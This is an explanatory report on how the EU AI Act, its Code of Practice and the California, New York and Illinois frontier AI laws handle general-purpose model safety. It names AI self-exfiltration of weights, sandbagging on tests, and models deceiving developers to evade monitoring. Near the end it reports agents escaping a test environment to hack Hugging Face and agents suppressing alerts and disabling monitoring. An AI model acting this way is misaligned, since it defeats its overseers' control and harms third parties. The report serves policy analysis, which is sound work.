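The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition was written for AI systems. In applying it to models, the European Commission added serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's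 control. Without this addition, a provider could have argued that the theft of a model was not a reportable incident until someone used the model to cause harm.

### Modified models and older models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes another firm's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

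If the firm can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model. A firm above the limit has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model counts as posing it too, and the firm must meet the notification requirement and the four added duties.

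The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use this much compute. A weakness of the test is that someone can often remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider if it decided that the systemic risk had changed significantly. It hasn't explained how it would identify such cases.

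Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They also don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data where this is impossible or disproportionately difficult, as long as they disclose and justify the omission.

The later deadline may also cover new versions of older models, because the Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A version released in 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 if it builds on a run that produced a model already on sale in July 2025. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to work out which deadline applies to each model and to document their reasoning.

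### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or where it trained the model. A provider places a model on the market by offering it for download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot, even for free, as long as it does so in the course of a commercial activity.

Before placing a model on the EU market, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption. The representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

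A model can also reach Europe without its developer selling it there. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Japanese firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market, with the American developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out the model's distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the Japanese firm becomes the provider and would have to document a model it did not train.

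### The powers in force since August 2026

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce Chapter V. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a series of steps. The office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

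A provider can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition cases.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount is the maximum for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. The fixed amount can be harsher for small companies, since €15 million is 30% of turnover for a start-up that earns €50 million a year. Having to withdraw a model from the EU market could hurt a large company more than a fine, because the company would lose the model's revenue there for as long as the ban lasted.

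The Commission doesn't approve models before their release, so it is important that it notices problems early. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on general-purpose models to report the provider.

Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough people. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

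According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail. The mildest of those powers is the request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect.

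### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 barely changed the duties in Chapter V. The consolidated texts on the European Commission's *Article 52* and *Article 53* pages have the same wording as in 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on the original date.

The main change for providers is that the AI Office now supervises an AI system if the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model therefore deals with one regulator for both. While the amendments were still under negotiation, Christoph warned that these added duties would stretch the AI Office's staff further.

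The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 53 already requires a model's provider to give information to the firms that build on it, partly to help them meet their own duties under the Act. But many of those firms won't have to meet the high-risk rules for another year or more.

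### Are the duties too vague?

Much of Chapter V is written in loose terms such as "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and "state of the art". A company could spend heavily on testing and still not know whether it had complied, and it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover if it had not. A regulator could also struggle to prove a breach.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice because testing methods change faster than the EU can amend a law. A code is also easier to replace if it turns out to be wrong. Under Article 56, the AI Office must organise the drafting and may invite all providers of general-purpose models and the national authorities to take part, with support from academics, civil society groups and firms that build on the models.

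Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission encourages it. For companies that sign, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code, and it may reduce any fines in recognition of commitments they have kept. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

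Companies that help to write the code could push for weak rules. To guard against this, the Act requires the AI Office and a board of national representatives to judge whether the code is adequate and publish their assessment. If they had found it inadequate, or if it had not been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead.

The code gives more legal certainty to companies that sign it than to those that don't. A company that doesn't sign has to rely on the general wording of Articles 53 and 55 and the Commission's reading of it, unless it is willing to go to court. Even signatories get less certainty than they would from a harmonised European standard, because a company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply.

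## The EU Code of Practice: what a safety report contains

The AI Act leaves the practical details of its duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led that chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

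### Who has signed the code

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that companies can use the code to show they comply with the Act. But according to the code's objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a company had followed the code and broken the law.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, and the large American developers among them are still on the list.

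Meta declined to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called it "over-reach", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not signatories either. Google signed despite worrying that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes Google's complaints about departures from EU copyright law and "steps that slow approvals".

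*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a company could decline. Signatories get a seat on a task force, led by the AI Office, that works on guidance and technical developments. The task force first met on 30 January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

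### From the framework to the release decision

Suppose a company has signed the code and is training its first model with systemic risk. It notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 September.

The company first needs a safety framework. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets two deadlines for approving it, four weeks after the notification and two weeks before the release. Here the earlier deadline is 31 May. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

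The framework sorts models into measurable tiers of capability for each main risk, and describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier. For biological weapons, one tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to release models. It must review the framework at least once a year after the release.

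Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
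- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The first three named risks resemble the examples in Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Manipulation was more controversial, but the drafters kept it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model and is therefore hard to measure in the model itself.

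For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testers have to match the skills and tools of realistic attackers, because a model that fails a task when asked once may succeed with better instructions or more computing power. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check whether the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

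The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If they aren't acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It may also have to withdraw a model already on the market.

Each company writes its own criteria for this decision and has to justify them. The code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning.

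The code is more specific about which attackers a company must protect its model against. They include a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. They also include insiders, a category that covers an AI model trying to copy its own weights. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal its model must plan for them too. The security commitment doesn't apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

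### What goes into the model report

The company collects the results in a model report for the AI Office. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, its training, its versions and its expected uses, including any use in developing or overseeing other models
- the principles that the company wants the model to follow, and its system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before a user's first message
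- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, how the company obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- the safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures
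- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator tested the model
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ
- other developments that could change the risks, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning that people find harder to read.

The random samples are especially useful because a low test score can have several causes. A score of 20% on a hacking test could mean that the model can't do most of the tasks, that it refused them, or that a software bug stopped it. The AI Office can begin to tell which by reading the samples, and it can ask for more.

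The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market, so it might not receive the report until 1 September. The company can't remove anything from it unless national security laws require it to. This exception could matter for American companies with classified test results.

If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risks and the developments that could change those reasons. The AI Office might then not see the detailed test results until three weeks after the public started using the model. The report records the company's decision, and the company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to reply to it.

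The company must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen because of a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better test that reveals abilities earlier tests missed. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

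For its most capable models, a company must also send an update at least every six months, which in the example means by about 1 March 2028. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the code already treats as safe.

### Conditions for evaluators

Outside evaluators have to test the model in addition to the company's own staff. They must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, protect confidential information, and be financially and operationally independent of the company. The company must give its own team and the outsiders adequate:

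- **access** to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- **information**, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- **time**, for which the code recommends at least 20 business days for most risks and methods
- **resources**, including computing power and engineering support.

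The version with the fewest safeguards matters because an evaluator who sees only the finished product may learn that the model refuses to help with a weapon, but not whether it could help. For a release on 1 September, a 20-day evaluation would have to start by 4 August.

After the release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would make the risk materially worse.

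A company can release a model without an outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other reason to think it materially riskier. The reference model must have gone through the code's full process or been on the market before July 2025. Markus Anderljung, one of the drafters, described the outside evaluation requirement as covering models that might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. His description is a little looser than the text, which requires the company to know the reference model well. The reference model will therefore usually have to be one of the company's own earlier models.

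The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

### The dispute over outside evaluation

The first draft of the code had a broader rule. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, companies would have had to ensure enough testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office and outside evaluators, before releasing any model with systemic risk.

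The technology industry objected to this part of the code throughout the drafting. In March 2025 Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) about "burdensome external risk assessments". The unsigned industry paper set out the argument in more detail:

- The Act requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't say who must do it, and recital 114 allows internal or external testing.
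- Few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks, and there are no agreed standards for judging them.
- Compulsory outside tests would therefore use up limited resources without clearly making models safer.

The paper recommended that the code encourage outside evaluation only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified evaluator.

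The usual reply is that companies should not judge the safety of their own models. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, welcomed the final rule for this reason. Companies have an interest in finding that a model is safe enough to sell, and an outside evaluator may try methods that the company's staff didn't think of. *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in February that Yoshua Bengio, one of the chapter's chairs, expected heavy pressure on the code and rejected some of the criticism. He wanted the code to put developers on an equal footing. A rule that only careful companies followed would have slowed them down and let their competitors release models sooner.

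The think tank interface proposed requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only when a four-week search had found no qualified assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the drafters had weakened the code considerably since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The final rule is close to interface's proposal but adds the exception for similarly safe models. CCIA was still unhappy, and CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called the whole code's burden "disproportionate".

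As the industry points out, the Act doesn't explicitly require outside evaluators. A company that objects to using them can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way. But it might struggle to convince the AI Office with internal tests alone, since the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes outside evaluators as a "key element" in assessing and reducing systemic risks.

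The shortage of evaluators was the better argument, and the drafters answered it with the exception for companies that can't find an evaluator. But a company could rely on this exception routinely by setting its standards for evaluators unreasonably high. The AI Office has begun to deal with this. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and in October it published its response to their comments. A common scoring system would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody was qualified.

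Some of the companies have also changed their position in public and called for independent evaluators to work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed in September 2026 by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, welcomed these calls. The letter called for the evaluators to have full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings. It also called for them to examine the companies' training, oversight and safeguards as well as the models, which is more than the code requires of its outside evaluators.

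### Incident deadlines

The code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents into deadlines:

| First report due within | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying them out itself |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights |

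The deadline is counted from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, so the company can't wait for proof. The code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. This may be because it often takes longer to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death, while an early warning about stolen weights could help the authorities before the thief uses them. The word "irreversible" in the two-day rule is harder to defend. If a model helped to cause a blackout and engineers restored the power the next day, the company could argue that the two-day deadline didn't apply. It would still have to report within five days if the cause was a serious cyberattack.

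The first report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the company has done or thinks the authorities should do. The company can add its analysis of the underlying cause later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

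The industry paper also proposed removing a duty to report near misses, events that could have become serious incidents. The final code doesn't require companies to file a separate report for each near miss. But a near miss can be a reason to update the model report, and companies must report any pattern of near misses that seems connected to a serious incident.

### What the public sees

The public has no right to see the model report. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The company can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

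The company initially decides whether publication is necessary. It could argue that it isn't, because the AI Office already has the full report, but this would be hard to defend for a new and more capable model, whose risks outside researchers could help assess. The AI Frontiers commentary favoured full reports with only the dangerous details removed, but described the summaries as a significant improvement. At the time, several companies had published no safety framework, and many documents that companies released with their models left out safety evaluations.

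### The Transparency chapter

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is much shorter and covers the ordinary documentation that the Act requires. A company must protect this documentation from unintended changes and keep old versions for ten years after placing the model on the market. If a firm building on the model needs more information, the company should normally answer within 14 days.

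Companies can document their models by filling in the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who may see each item. National authorities have to request the items marked for them through the AI Office.

The amount of detail depends on the reader. The AI Office could see that the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A national authority would see that it has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and took on the order of 10^25 FLOP. A firm building on the model would see the same parameter range and nothing about the compute, but it would learn what hardware and software the model needs, which the form doesn't provide to either regulator.

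Other items cover how the company looked for illegal content and bias in its training data. The form recommends about 400 words on the training process and only 20 on the model's architecture. The industry paper had objected to giving exact figures for the amount of training data and to reporting the compute needed to run a model. Both remain in the form, but only the AI Office gets the more precise data figures. National authorities get figures rounded to one significant figure, and firms building on the model get none. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation, but doesn't require it.

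## State laws and federal bills: where mandatory US reporting now sits

American developers have had no federal duty to report on the safety of their models since January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. California's S.B. 53 has required such reports since 1 January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Third Way, notes that the federal government still does not regulate how companies develop these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so S.B. 53 alone reaches much of the industry.

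### Who S.B. 53 covers

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote S.B. 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024. S.B. 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). President Biden used the same threshold in Executive Order 14110.

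The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is over the threshold. But the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's huge model does not seem to become a frontier developer.

The stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a low-revenue subsidiary.

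Most of the law concerns *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
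- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The wording on human oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a power company, the attack does not seem to count, however much damage it does.

### The framework and why it binds its author

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which safeguards are good enough.

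Companies had published frameworks like this before, but they faced no legal penalty for ignoring them. S.B. 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

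A weakness of this approach is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it commits only to "consider appropriate measures" rather than to delay a dangerous model, the state has almost nothing to enforce.

### What developers publish at release and what they send in confidence

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report contains little beyond ordinary product information: a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any.

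A company can put all this in the model card it would publish anyway. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so models that a company uses only internally need no transparency report. However, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

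### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
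2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the company would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. The EU code would require the company to report the theft within five days, whether or not it had caused any harm.

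Employees can raise concerns that don't meet the definition of an incident. The law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a journalist.

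A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

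Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### What New York and Illinois do differently

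New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely tracks S.B. 53, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

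The most important difference for developers is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. The IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* shows that this deadline was in the original bill, along with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The deal Hochul announced in December 2025 allowed up to $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new maximum at $1 million per violation.

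New York also put a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, in charge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's broad power to write and enforce rules. The department could therefore make New York's duties more detailed than California's without new legislation.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same template, but it was the first in the country to require an independent audit. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The developer must publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed.

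Under S.B. 53, hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it has followed its framework. An audit of this kind addresses that problem, but it only checks compliance. A company could pass by running every test and applying every safeguard it promised, and its model could still be dangerous because the company had promised too little.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 |
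|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main state bodies | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
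| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties, 1 January 2028 for audits |

Illinois has the same 24-hour deadline as California for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the duty to have a framework among those that take effect later, along with the audits. The delay should make little practical difference, because the large developers already have to publish a framework in California.

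Illinois also reserves the regulation of AI to the state, so Chicago, for example, cannot add its own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this among the law's distinctive features, although S.B. 53 already overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The first year of S.B. 53

The large developers were mostly ready for the publication duties. Anthropic posted a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, before the law took effect, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework.

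The first public accusation of an S.B. 53 violation came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for such a model against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because S.B. 53 sets such a low floor, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026).

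OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified this in the model's safety report. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported. This is a poor defence if companies are supposed to be bound by what they wrote, since a developer could leave a promise unclear and decide what it meant when releasing a model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules first. The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and it has not announced a penalty.

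In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet S.B. 53's reporting threshold. The attack did not clearly fit any incident on the law's list. It injured nobody and did nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The closest match is the fourth kind of incident, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the agents were in a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI would have had a good argument that escaping was not deception.

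An AI system had escaped its developer's control and attacked another company, but a law meant to give the state early warning of such incidents did not require the developer to report it. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

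*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement S.B. 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. It says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government checks their claims. By that standard, an incident definition that excludes nearly everything short of a disaster is a serious flaw, because the state will learn little from incident reports until a disaster happens.

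The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary starting 1 January 2027, but it will combine the reports and leave out names. OpenAI has since said that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That is closer to the fourth kind of incident because it happened outside a test. If OpenAI reported it to California, the report is confidential.

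Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older, more general laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

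The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, so 400 proven violations would equal one maximum penalty under S.B. 53. But Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, while S.B. 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines. Other states can use their general laws in the same way. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, but it joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

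### Washington's attempts to displace the state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. After that defeat in Congress, Trump issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order set up a litigation task force and threatened to withhold federal broadband money.

The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested using its powers to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in a letter described in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

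EPIC is right about the order itself. According to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the test case in court concerns Colorado's AI law, not any of the three frontier laws.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and stop states from regulating AI development, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers. Under this plan California would probably lose S.B. 53 but could still bring a case like the one against OpenAI, at least the part based on consumer protection.

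Members of Congress then proposed several versions of a national law:

- **The Great American AI Act**, a draft of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create federal duties for frontier developers and override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent basis in statute.
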